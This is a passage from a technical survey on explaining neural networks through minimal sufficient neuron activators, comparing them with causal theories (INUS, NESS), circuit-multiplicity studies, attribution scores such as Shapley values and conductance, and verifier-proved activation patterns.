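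The minimal activators of N2,2 are "N1,1 active" and "N1,0 active and N1,2 inactive". A blocking set must contain N1,1 and at least one of the other two, so the minimal blocking sets are {N1,1, N1,0} and {N1,1, N1,2}. Conversely, the minimal sets that share a neuron with each blocking set are {N1,1} and {N1,0, N1,2}, the parents in the two activators.

The same answer follows from the weights, without a list of activators. A set is blocking if the weights of the remaining parents add up to less than the neuron's threshold, which is 1.41 for N2,2. N1,1 alone does not block N2,2, because the other two weights add up to 1.45. Taking the parents with the largest weights first again gives the smallest blocking set. In the earlier estimate for wide layers at τ = 0.3, an activator needed 71% of the combined weight size, so a blocking set needs just over 29%. The about 11% of parents with the largest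 weights account for that much.

Losing the guarantee is not the same as turning the neuron off. Suppose a researcher clamps each blocking set of N2,2 to its least helpful values and leaves the remaining parent free:

| Clamped parents | Total at N2,2 | Output | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1,0 and N1,1 at 0 | −0.14 to 0 | 0.465 to 0.5 | ambiguous |
| N1,1 at 0, N1,2 at 1 | −0.14 to 1.17 | 0.465 to 0.763 | ambiguous or active |

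Neither set can make N2,2 inactive, and the second can't even stop it from being active. If N1,0 outputs 1, that alone activates N2,2. The only reason "N1,0 active" is not an activator by itself is that an active N1,0 might output as little as 0.7.

An absolute explanation guarantees a prediction for every input that matches it. Ignatiev and colleagues define a counterexample as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a different prediction. Their duality theorem shows that every absolute explanation conflicts with every counterexample on at least one feature. Otherwise some input would match both, and the model would have to give it two predictions.

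In their restaurant example, the model has two explanations for "wait" and three counterexamples:

| Guarantees "wait" | Guarantees "don't wait" |
|---|---|
| some patrons, and an estimated wait of at most 60 minutes | an estimated wait of over 60 minutes |
| a weekend, a price below the top level, and an estimated wait of at most 60 minutes | not a weekend, and the number of patrons is not "some" |
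| | a top-level price, and the number of patrons is not "some" |

Each entry on the left conflicts with each entry on the right. Ignatiev and colleagues add that, given the complete list on one side, one can compute the other by finding all the minimal consistent sets that conflict with every entry in the given list.

For neurons with a tolerance, an activator and an inactivator of the same neuron still always conflict on some parent, but one can't compute the inactivators from the activators. For N2,2, the calculation would give "N1,0 and N1,1 inactive" and "N1,1 inactive and N1,2 active", but N2,2 has no inactivators. The calculation fails because the theorem assumes that whatever rules out one prediction establishes another, whereas a neuron that is not active may be ambiguous rather than inactive.

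A later duality result, which *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes from this one, fits blocking sets better. It concerns a single input and its contrastive explanations, the minimal sets of features whose values could be changed to get a different prediction. These are the minimal hitting sets of the input's minimal sufficient reasons, and vice versa. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the idea to Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems. The blocking sets of N2,2 are the contrastive explanations of the case where every parent is only just in its helpful state. From there, changing N1,1 to 0 and N1,2 to 1 lowers the output to 0.685, while changing N1,1 alone leaves it at 0.706.

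The duality also helps with computation. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, but modern solvers can do it in practice. Collecting contrastive examples and then finding a smallest set that hits them all is often faster than searching for a smallest explanation directly. Researchers who search for circuits use blocking subgraphs in a similar way.

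### INUS conditions and the NESS test

Philosophers of causation have long studied effects that can come about in several ways. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, discusses experts who conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, because the fire needed flammable material and the absence of a suitably placed sprinkler. Mackie calls the short circuit an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

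"N1,0 active" has almost exactly this role for N2,2. It is insufficient alone, but it is an indispensable part of the activator that also requires N1,2 to be inactive. That activator is unnecessary because N1,1 can activate N2,2 instead. Mackie also requires that the minimal sufficient conditions, joined by "or", be necessary for the result. N2,2 does not meet this requirement, because it outputs 0.800 when its parents output 0.5, 0.5 and 0, although neither activator applies. Strictly, then, "N1,0 active" is only part of a minimal sufficient condition.

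The NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") applies to particular events. It comes from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, and Wright developed it further. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) formally states that A is a cause of B if A belongs to a set of events that all occurred, the set is sufficient for B, and the set without A is not.

The two accounts differ on overdetermination, where more than one sufficient set is present. Suppose a researcher clamps the parents of N2,2 to 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, so that both activators apply. On Mackie's basic account, "A caused P" implies that no sufficient condition without A was present, so neither N1,0 nor N1,1 caused the activation. Under the NESS test, both are causes, as is the inactive N1,2. Under a simple counterfactual test, none of the three is a cause, because N2,2 stays active if any one of them is set to the value least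 favorable to activation. Mackie's later book, *The Cement of the Universe*, defines a cause as necessary in the circumstances, and *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* lists overdetermination among the problems he had to face there. The NESS answer seems the most useful for a network, since the neuron is on and only its parents could have turned it on.

But the NESS test depends on what "sufficient" means, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* criticizes its proponents for never defining the word. In the example network, the definition determines whether N1,1 counts as a cause at the input (0.9, 0.8, 0.1), where only the activator {N1,1} applies. With free values, the empty set is not sufficient, so N1,1 is a cause, but with reachable values N2,2 is always active, so the empty set is already sufficient and N1,1 is not a cause. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*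 (2008) defines sufficiency as a version of strong sufficiency, and finds that the resulting test agrees with a leading counterfactual definition of causation in many cases.

Preemption is a different problem. In an example from *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020), a trainee assassin shoots the victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee's shot is the cause, but the victim would have died without it. The NESS test handles this case because it counts only events that occurred, and the supervisor never fired. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) argues that treating a possible cause as preempted requires independent evidence. Preemption can't occur within a single step of a layered network, since all the parents contribute at once, but it can occur across several layers.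 In language models, some attention heads (components that move information between words) take over when researchers remove others, so a removal experiment alone could suggest that the original head did nothing.

### Which sufficient set is the explanation?

If several sets are each sufficient, presenting one of them as the explanation may seem arbitrary. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested how serious this problem is for circuits, the parts of a network that researchers propose as sufficient to reproduce a behaviour. They trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

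Méloux and colleagues removed parts of this network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still gave every correct answer. They then found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's steps when they intervened. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways.

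As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first method. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

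Méloux and colleagues count two of these explanations as incompatible when they attribute different algorithms to the same neurons in a circuit. Different activators of a neuron don't conflict in this way. Both activators of N2,2 are true, for example. Joining all of a neuron's minimal activators with "or", as Wilhelm and colleagues do, gives a single explanation that is unique at a given tolerance.

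Dehghani notes that a McCulloch-Pitts neuron, which is either on or off, is fully described by the class of preceding events sufficient for its firing. For a neuron with graded outputs, a list of sufficient activators can miss cases in which the neuron is active. If the parents of N2,2 varied independently and evenly between 0 and 1, N2,2 would be active for about 78% of combinations, but its two activators would cover only about 36%. The list can also be far too long to read, and shortening it again requires a choice among sufficient sets. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can settle that choice, since it would mean rejecting an entirely different explanation for having one extra neuron. They suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation only has to support prediction or control.

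Similarly, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two subnetworks of a language model that overlap by only 4.1% but both perform perfectly on a test of identifying a sentence's indirect object. Researchers disagree about whether such alternatives are different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for one copying task, using words of different frequencies. The circuits had different connections, but the connections that differed also helped on words of other frequencies. A core shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in all but the smallest model. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found that its alternative circuits were not interchangeable. The answer may well depend on the task and on how researchers extract the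 circuits.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested groups of neurons in three small language models that answered questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and replaced their values with the ones they had for a simpler question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This often changed the preferred answer from Scar to Simba. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it.

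Such alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its original answer. They appeared in 13 of the 15 less confident cases and 4 of the 13 confident ones, although Yavuz chose the cut-off between the two groups after seeing some of the data. In the other nine confident cases, any two successful subsets shared a neuron. This does not show that any single neuron was necessary, since the sets {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c} also overlap in pairs but have no neuron common to all three.

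### Unstated background conditions

Neuroscientists often call a group of brain cells necessary for a behaviour if silencing it stops the behaviour, and sufficient if activating it produces the behaviour. Grace Lindsay criticises this practice in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited*. She cites a brainstem region that researchers described as necessary and sufficient for the structure of mouse cries. But a mouse also needs vocal cords and lungs to cry. Less trivially, chemicals called neuromodulators can change how the circuits between the stimulated cells and the behaviour respond. Experimenters usually can't observe all these conditions, so a slightly different experiment may give a different result. Lindsay mentions a proposal to say "indispensable and inducing" instead, and concludes that sufficiency is always conditional.

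Mackie called part of this background the causal field. For example, the answer to what causes influenza depends on whether the question is about people in general or only those already exposed to the virus. For a sufficient activator, the field is explicit and consists of the neuron's weights and bias, the tolerance, and the limits on the parents' outputs. No unobserved state of the layer can invalidate the guarantee, so Lindsay's criticism largely doesn't apply to the activator itself. But she also argues that researchers should model the process behind a behaviour instead of listing conditions for it, and that point still applies to a rule that leaves out how the parents became active.

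The criticism applies much more strongly to experiments that change neurons and observe the output, even when the researcher has every weight. In a separate test, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a model answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities, and the correct answer's lead over the alternative shrank by 27%. Replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions made almost no difference, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on that constant signal, and Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carried anything specific to a particular question.

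## How attribution and influential-neuron methods differ

Attribution methods explain a network by scoring how much each neuron contributes to the output. Influential neurons are those with high scores. Wilhelm and colleagues contrast their approach with one such method, Neuron Shapley, which they say identifies the most influential neurons but does not establish logical connections between them.

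### Four scores

In the formulas below, F is the network output the analyst wants to explain, and y is the output of one hidden neuron. The gradient ∂F/∂y is the rate at which F changes as y changes.

The simplest score that uses the gradient is activation times gradient:

y × ∂F/∂y

This estimates how much F would fall if y dropped to 0, assuming F kept changing at its current rate. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) points out that the estimate fails when the output has levelled off. Suppose a network doubles its input to get y, then outputs y up to a maximum of 1. For an input of 1, y is 2 and the output is 1. Small changes in y then have no effect on the output, so the score is 0, even though the output would be 0 if y were 0.

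Dhamdhere and colleagues propose a different score, conductance, which adds up effects along a whole path. The analyst chooses a baseline input, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the actual input (α = 1). The conductance of the neuron is

∫ (∂F/∂y) × (dy/dα) dα

In the example, y rises from 0 to 2 and the output follows it for the first half of the path, so the conductance is 1. The conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) showed that the original formula, a sum over the input features, is equivalent to the shorter form above, which is easier to compute.

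Internal influence is the average gradient over a distribution P of inputs:

∫ (∂F/∂y at input x) × P(x) dx

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, let P cover a single input, all images of cats or a whole dataset, so the score can describe a class as well as one decision. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the score can have the wrong sign. If a neuron y equals −x, where x is the input, and the network outputs y, then raising x from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 0 to −1, but y has an influence of +1. Raising y does raise the output, so whether the sign is wrong depends on whether the question is about the effect of changing y or its role in the effect of changing x.

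Neuron Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, introduced, applies a formula from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Let V(S) be the network's performance when only the neurons in the set S work normally. With n neurons in total, neuron i gets the score

φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. Equivalently, φᵢ is the average gain in performance when neuron i joins the network, if neurons join one at a time in random order. This is the only way to divide the total performance among the neurons that gives zero to neurons that never make a difference, gives equal scores to interchangeable neurons, and adds a neuron's scores together when performance measures are added together.

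### Removing high-scoring neurons

Ghorbani and Zou scored the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. A filter is a neuron that the network applies at every position in an image. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of images, without retraining the network. Exact scores would require testing every possible set of filters, so they removed filters in randomly sampled orders and focused on those whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain.

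Removing the ten filters with the highest scores cut the network's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. Reducing accuracy to chance required removing 30 filters, or about twice as many when Ghorbani and Zou chose them by conductance. They also removed the filters with the most negative scores from a network that classified faces by gender, which raised its accuracy on black women from 54.7% to 81.9%.

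Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters for one image at a time. On 100 images, removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters was enough to change the prediction. Conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the effect of removing a single filter, compared with 0.49 for internal influence and 0.07 for activation alone. Activation times gradient had the highest correlation, at 0.92. Dhamdhere and colleagues note that the test favours this method, because removing one filter is much like measuring a gradient.

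These experiments show that the filters are necessary to the network, not that they are sufficient. Ghorbani and Zou skipped very small sets of filters to save time, because a network with so few filters left has almost no accuracy.

Leino and colleagues came closer to testing sufficiency. They kept only the most influential of the 4,096 neurons in one layer of VGG16, another image classifier, and set the rest to 0. The reduced network recognised 71% of the chainsaw images, compared with 14% for the full network, and neither gave any false alarms. They tried many sizes of reduced network and kept the best, but as few as 1% of the neurons could match the full network's performance on a class. This result is still much weaker than a sufficient activator, because it covers only the test images and a single value, 0, for the other neurons.

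These studies are from 2018 and 2020 and concern image classifiers. For language models, researchers now combine scores for many units into attribution graphs, which trace an output back through the layers.

### "And" and "or"

Even in the simplest case, a ranking of single neurons can fail to show that there are several sufficient sets. Suppose two logistic neurons have the same parents, a and b, which are both on and each have a weight of 10. One neuron has a bias of −12 and computes "a and b". The other has a bias of −5 and computes "a or b".

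To calculate the Shapley values, let the payoff be 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, and let each parent be off until it joins. The "and" neuron turns on when the last parent joins, and the "or" neuron turns on when the first one does. If the parents join in a random order, each is equally likely to be first or last, so all four Shapley values are one half.

| | "a and b" | "a or b" |
|---|---|---|
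| Shapley values of a and b | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Effect of removing only a, or only b | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Minimal sufficient activators at τ = 0.3 | {a, b} | {a}; {b} |

If parent a later turns off, the "and" neuron turns off too, while the "or" neuron stays on. This can be predicted from the sufficient sets but not from the Shapley values. Removing one parent at a time distinguishes the two neurons, but it gives both parents of the "or" neuron a score of zero, as if neither mattered. Multiplying each parent's output by its weight gives every parent a score of 10 for both neurons, because the neurons differ only in their bias, which this calculation leaves out.

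As Ghorbani and Zou note, their score takes interactions into account because it averages over every combination of neurons. But the average does not show what the interactions are. For example, if a neuron has 20 equally weighted parents that are all on, each gets a Shapley value of 1/20, whether it takes one, ten or all of them to activate the neuron.

### Scoring the running example

For the input (0.9, 0.8, 0.1), the total at N2,2 is 1.687. N1,0 contributes 0.574, N1,1 contributes 1.184 and N1,2 contributes −0.071. Activation times gradient gives the same scores, as do the Shapley values for the total if a removed neuron outputs 0. Both methods therefore attribute about a third of the total to N1,0. But N1,0 is ambiguous for this input, and the only activator in force is "N1,1 active".

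The attribution explanation measures how much each neuron affects the strength of N2,2's activation, while the influential-neuron explanation identifies which neurons determine whether N2,2 is active. Setting N1,0 to 0 would lower the output of N2,2 from 0.844 to 0.753, but N2,2 would still be active. Shapley values can also show which neurons determine whether N2,2 is active, if the payoff is 1 when it is active and 0 otherwise. N1,1 then gets the full score of 1 and the others get 0, because N1,1 brings the total above the required 0.847 with or without the others, and they cannot reach it without N1,1.

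The credit also depends on the baseline. For a simple weighted sum, a neuron's conductance is its weight multiplied by the change in its output from the baseline. The following table uses this to score the total at N2,2 for the same input:

| Baseline | N1,0 | N1,1 | N1,2 | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hidden neurons output 0 | 0.574 | 1.184 | −0.071 | 1.687 |
| Input (0, 0, 0) | −0.081 | 0.454 | −0.001 | 0.372 |
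| Input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.071 | 0.172 | 0.029 | 0.272 |

With an all-zero input as the baseline, every hidden neuron starts at 0.5. N1,0 then falls to 0.438, so its score is negative. With inputs of 0.5 as the baseline, N1,0 gets about a quarter of the credit. All three rows are correct, but each compares the decision with a different baseline. A sufficient activator needs a tolerance but no baseline.

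### Where scores have the advantage

Attribution scores are still available when no activator applies. At the input (0, 0, 1), N2,2 is active with an output of 0.721, but neither of its activators holds. The contributions are 0.376, 0.697 and −0.123, and the largest still comes from N1,1. Scores can even explain N1,0, which has no sufficient activator. When the input (0, 1, 0) activates it, they attribute the activation entirely to the second input.

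Scores also work for ReLU and other activation functions without an upper limit, because they use observed outputs instead of a worst case. In a layer with 4,096 parents, where the earlier estimate gave activators of more than a thousand members, an analyst can still list the ten largest contributions. This list is short enough to read, but it provides no guarantee.

Another advantage of scores is that they do not reduce a neuron to on or off. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each neuron in an image classifier to 0 in turn and measured how the network's accuracy and error changed on each image. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only about 1.5% of its total effect, and the top half accounted for 77%. One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. A rule about when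 this neuron is "active" could easily miss its response to the animals.

### Methods in between

Some methods look for a set of neurons instead of scoring each one, but offer no guarantee. One approach finds the smallest set that preserves the network's output for a given input when all other neurons are set to 0. In 2021, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues showed in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* that such a set can have little to do with how the network produced the output. If one neuron keeps another off, setting the first to 0 turns the second on, and the second may then help produce the same output. The search can therefore select a neuron that was off when the network made its decision.

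Khakzar and colleagues designed a search for neurons that were off, to show how large this problem can get. When the search kept 10% of the neurons in VGG16, about 69% of those had originally been off. For an existing method that was not looking for such neurons, the figure was still about 8%. A sufficient activator avoids the problem because it explains a decision only if its parents were in the required states at the time.

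Khakzar and colleagues instead select the neurons with the largest contributions, using either activation times gradient or a sum of gradients along a path. Inactive neurons always score zero. The researchers then hold all the remaining neurons at their original values and prove that the simplified network is linear in some region around the input. The gradient in that region shows which pixels matter. This explanation is local, and the proof covers only the simplified network.

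Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022), in *NeuCEPT*, select neurons by the information they carry. For each layer, they look for a Markov blanket of the output, the smallest set of neurons such that, once their values are known, the rest of the layer adds no information about the output. Finding this set exactly is NP-hard, so they use a statistical method that controls precision, the share of selected neurons that belong in the set. This guarantee applies to the selection of neurons, not to the network's output.

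A Markov blanket lists neurons without specifying whether they are on or off, much like a global sufficient reason. It also depends on the inputs and on what counts as the output. If the inputs of the example network vary over their whole range, the blanket for the exact output of N2,2 contains all three hidden neurons, including N1,2, whose weight is only −0.14. If only the state of N2,2 at τ = 0.3 matters, the blanket is empty because N2,2 is always active.

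Vu and colleagues use the selected neurons to group decisions that the network seems to reach in the same way. They applied this to CheXNet, which detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Overall, 60.6% of its pneumonia predictions were correct, compared with 91.3% in one group of 180 and 36.7% in another group of 150. In an image classifier, they found a neuron that separated pictures of a single goldfish from pictures of a shoal. It was not among the most active neurons for goldfish, so ranking neurons by activation would have missed it.

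*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) connects scores and sufficient sets more directly. It defines a condition's probability of sufficiency as the chance of the outcome when the condition holds, like the precision of an anchor. The condition's probability of necessity is the chance that it holds when the outcome occurs.

Many feature-attribution methods calculate Shapley values by fixing some features at their actual values and averaging the prediction over random values of the rest. Watson and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no predictions this average is the probability of sufficiency of the fixed features. A feature's Shapley value is therefore its average effect on that probability. If a and b are both on, and a parent that is not fixed is equally likely to be on or off, the probabilities for the two neurons are:

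| Fixed parents | "a and b" | "a or b" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 25% | 75% |
| a only, or b only | 50% | 100% |
| both | 100% | 100% |

The sufficient sets are those with entries of 100%, so the entries distinguish "and" from "or" before they are averaged into Shapley values. The Shapley values are 3/8 for each parent of the "and" neuron and 1/8 for each parent of the "or" neuron. These values differ because the "or" neuron is usually on anyway, but they no longer show which sets are sufficient.

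Watson and colleagues therefore keep the sets. Their method finds the minimal conditions whose probability of sufficiency reaches a chosen threshold, then reports how many cases of the outcome those conditions cover together. A higher threshold gives more reliable conditions but usually lower coverage. Their search favors completeness over speed, so it is practical only for a moderate number of features. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) also connects sufficiency and necessity to Shapley values, and reports that many common attribution methods do not reliably find sufficient or necessary features.

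### The dispute over Shapley values

Critics argue that Shapley values can be misleading as well as incomplete. They use a definition from formal explanation, in which a feature is relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason for that decision. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even exact Shapley values can be nonzero for an irrelevant feature and zero for a relevant one.

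An "or" neuron with input a on and input b off is a simple example. The only minimal sufficient set is {a}, so b is irrelevant. But fixing b at "off" before a is known lowers the chance that the neuron is on from 75% to 50%. If a is already fixed at "on", b makes no difference. Averaging the two effects gives b a Shapley value of −1/8.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* gives the example of a college that uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities each student will do. The model predicts 1 for every honours student. Among other students, it predicts 4 for arts students from non-urban homes, 7 for arts students from urban homes, and 0 for the rest. For an honours student from an urban home who studies science, honours status alone guarantees the prediction of 1.

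If every combination of features is equally likely, the Shapley values are 0 for honours status, 1/12 for the urban home and −1/2 for the field of study. Someone who read these scores as reasons would conclude that honours status, the only relevant feature, had nothing to do with the prediction.

The problem in this example comes partly from averaging the predicted numbers. If the payoff is instead 1 for the prediction "1" and 0 for any other, honours status gets 1/2 and the other two features get 0. This change does not solve the problem in general. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, for any number of variables.

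One could defend Shapley values as measuring something other than relevance. In the "or" example, b being off does make an active neuron less likely, and the value of −1/8 correctly reflects that. This justifies the number, but not reading it as a reason for the decision. Watson and colleagues cite an earlier complaint that there is no standard procedure for turning Shapley values into statements about a model's behaviour, so developers have to rely on their own idea of what the values mean.

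The critics have since tried to repair the scores. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that the flaws lie in how explanation methods currently use Shapley values, and propose a new definition to overcome them. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) describes other alternatives, including indices that political scientists use to measure voting power. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, still cite the use of Shapley values as a prime example of a provable lack of rigour.

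One simple repair sets the payoff to 1 if the fixed features guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature then never changes the payoff, so it scores zero. A relevant feature always scores above zero, because it completes at least one minimal sufficient set. In the "or" example with b off, a gets 1 and b gets 0. But when both parents are on, each still gets one half under both "and" and "or".

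## Sufficient neuron sets proved by verification tools

For networks too large to analyse by hand, researchers check guarantees over reachable values with a program called a verifier. Given a network, a region of inputs and a property of the output, the verifier searches the region for an input that breaks the property. It finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

For the example network, the region could be all inputs between 0 and 1, and the property could be that N2,2 outputs at least 0.7. A good verifier should prove this, since the lowest output in that region is 0.721. If the third input could go up to 2, the verifier should instead find a counterexample such as (0, 0, 2).

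Verifiers work best on ReLU networks, where each neuron is either off or on. For any one combination of these states, the network is linear and easy to check, but 300 neurons have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Verifiers therefore calculate bounds for each neuron, which show that many neurons can only be in one state, and split the search only on neurons that could be in either. The problem is NP-hard in general, although *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) reports rapid progress and names α,β-CROWN as the state of the art.

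Researchers test an activation pattern by adding its neuron states to the verification query. The tool then searches for an input in the region that produces those states but gets a different class. Because the search is over inputs, it considers only neuron values that some input in the region can produce.

### Patterns that guarantee a class

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, look for patterns of this kind, which they call decision patterns. A ReLU neuron counts as on if its output is above 0. Their small example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden layers of two neurons:

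a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b), d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b)

The network chooses class 1 if c is greater than d. For the input (1, −1), a and c are on, and b and d are off. The method starts from this full pattern and drops whole layers, beginning with the last, until the guarantee fails. The guarantee still holds without c and d, but it fails when a and b are dropped too. The method then tries dropping a and b one at a time. Without "b off", the pattern would include the input (4, 3), which gets class 2. Without "a on", it would include inputs for which c and d are both 0 and neither class wins. The minimal pattern is therefore "a on, b off".

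This takes at most one verifier call per layer plus one per neuron in the widest layer, or about 56 calls for six layers of 50 neurons. To keep the region simple, the pattern must include every neuron that feeds any neuron in it. Such patterns often apply to very few inputs, so Gopinath and colleagues also study patterns in a single layer. Single-layer patterns are closer to sufficient activators, but they guarantee the network's decision instead of the state of one neuron in the next layer.

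In the small network, the layer pattern is "c on, d off". Over reachable values, "c on" is enough, because when c is on, 0.5a is greater than 0.2b, which makes the total at d negative and turns d off. If c and d could take any values, d could be larger than c, and both conditions would be necessary.

For larger networks, Gopinath and colleagues learn layer patterns from data. They record which neurons are on for many inputs, train a decision tree to predict the class from these states, and use the verifier to check the resulting rules. One of their networks was for ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to avoid collisions. It had six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, such as "clear of conflict" and "strong left".

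A pattern in the fifth layer for "clear of conflict" matched 109,417 of the 384,221 inputs in their data. They could prove it, in five minutes, only after adding conditions until it fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. The shorter pattern summarized the data well, but the pattern they proved was close to a complete description of the layer.

Even a long pattern can serve as an intermediate step in another proof. One safety property required the network to output "clear of conflict" throughout an input region. Proving this directly took 31 minutes, while proving that every input in the region produces the pattern and that the pattern guarantees the output took seven minutes in total. Gopinath and colleagues also found that, for one combination of distance and angles between the aircraft, neither aircraft's speed affected the advice, and experts on the system confirmed this.

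Unlike methods that only find influential neurons, a layer pattern that passes the verifier also guarantees the prediction. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that automates the decision-tree method and allows numerical thresholds as well as on and off states. In a network for handwritten digits, it proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. But this rule concerns the last layer, which has one neuron per digit, so it does little more than restate the decision. For a rule for the digit 2 with 15 conditions in the layer before, the verifier ruled out six of the nine other digits and ran out of time on the remaining three. Both checks covered only the range of values that occurred in training examples fitting the rule.

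The 2025 paper also applies the tree method to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, but does not attempt a proof. One rule for recognising correctly classified images made no mistakes on the training data but was right only 67% of the time on new images. The published figures imply that CLIP classified about 67% of the new images correctly, so the rule was no better than picking images at random.

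### Minimal patterns across all layers

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, look for a pattern that covers as much of a class as possible. They mark a neuron as on if nearly all the training examples of the class (95% or 99%, depending on the network) turn it on, mark it as off if nearly all leave it off, and otherwise leave it open. If verification succeeds for this pattern, the Coarsen algorithm tries opening one neuron at a time and keeps it open if the proof still succeeds.

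One pass is enough to find a subset-minimal pattern, as it is for a single neuron's activators, because adding a state never breaks a guarantee. The following table gives the results for a breast cancer classifier with four layers of 32 neurons and a digit classifier with four layers of 256:

| Class | States in full pattern | States after Coarsen | Share of all neurons | Test examples covered, before and after | Estimated growth of region |
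|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer data, class 0 | 102 | 31 | 24% | 81%, 95% | 10⁵ times |
| Cancer data, class 1 | 93 | 32 | 25% | 80%, 94% | 10⁵ times |
| Digit 0 | 751 | 480 | 47% | 72%, 99% | 10⁸ times |
| Digit 1 | 745 | 491 | 48% | 70%, 99% | 10⁶ times |
| Digit 4 | 712 | 506 | 49% | 75%, 97% | 10⁹ times |

The growth figures are rough because Geng and colleagues estimate each region by fitting a box around one training example. The coverage figures are more informative. By comparison, the small neighbourhoods around known images that are usually used for verification contained none of the digit test images.

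Coarsen needed 751 verifier calls for the digit 0. A version that opens random groups of neurons needed only 33, but kept 532 states and covered 93% of the test images. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) instead reduces the verifier's work by reusing conflicts found in earlier calls. This is possible because the queries in a search for a minimal sufficient set of input features differ only in which features they fix.

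The patterns may not be minimal, since Geng and colleagues kept a neuron whenever the verifier exceeded five minutes. Their definition also accepts a weaker guarantee that holds only within a set distance of given examples. A pattern with 480 conditions can cover nearly all images of a digit, but it is too long for a person to use as an explanation. For VGG-19, where they studied 8,192 neurons, they could not verify patterns, so they estimated them from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change the prediction. These patterns excluded every adversarial image in a separate test, but this is evidence from samples rather than a proof.

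### Fixing neuron states to speed up the proof

Neuron states can also help prove explanations about the inputs. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) starts with one input and uses a logic solver to prove that the network cannot give it another class. Craig interpolation then extracts from the proof a more general condition on the inputs that still guarantees the class. The condition can relate several features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol level, whereas earlier methods gave a separate range for each feature. This took about 0.04 seconds per patient for a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, and about 10 seconds per image for a digit classifier with one layer of 200.

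The method scales poorly with depth. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf et al., 2026) tested it on networks with 50 neurons per layer, and it always timed out once the networks had four hidden layers. To address this, the paper fixes hidden neurons in the states they have for the given input, so the solver has to consider only one case for each.

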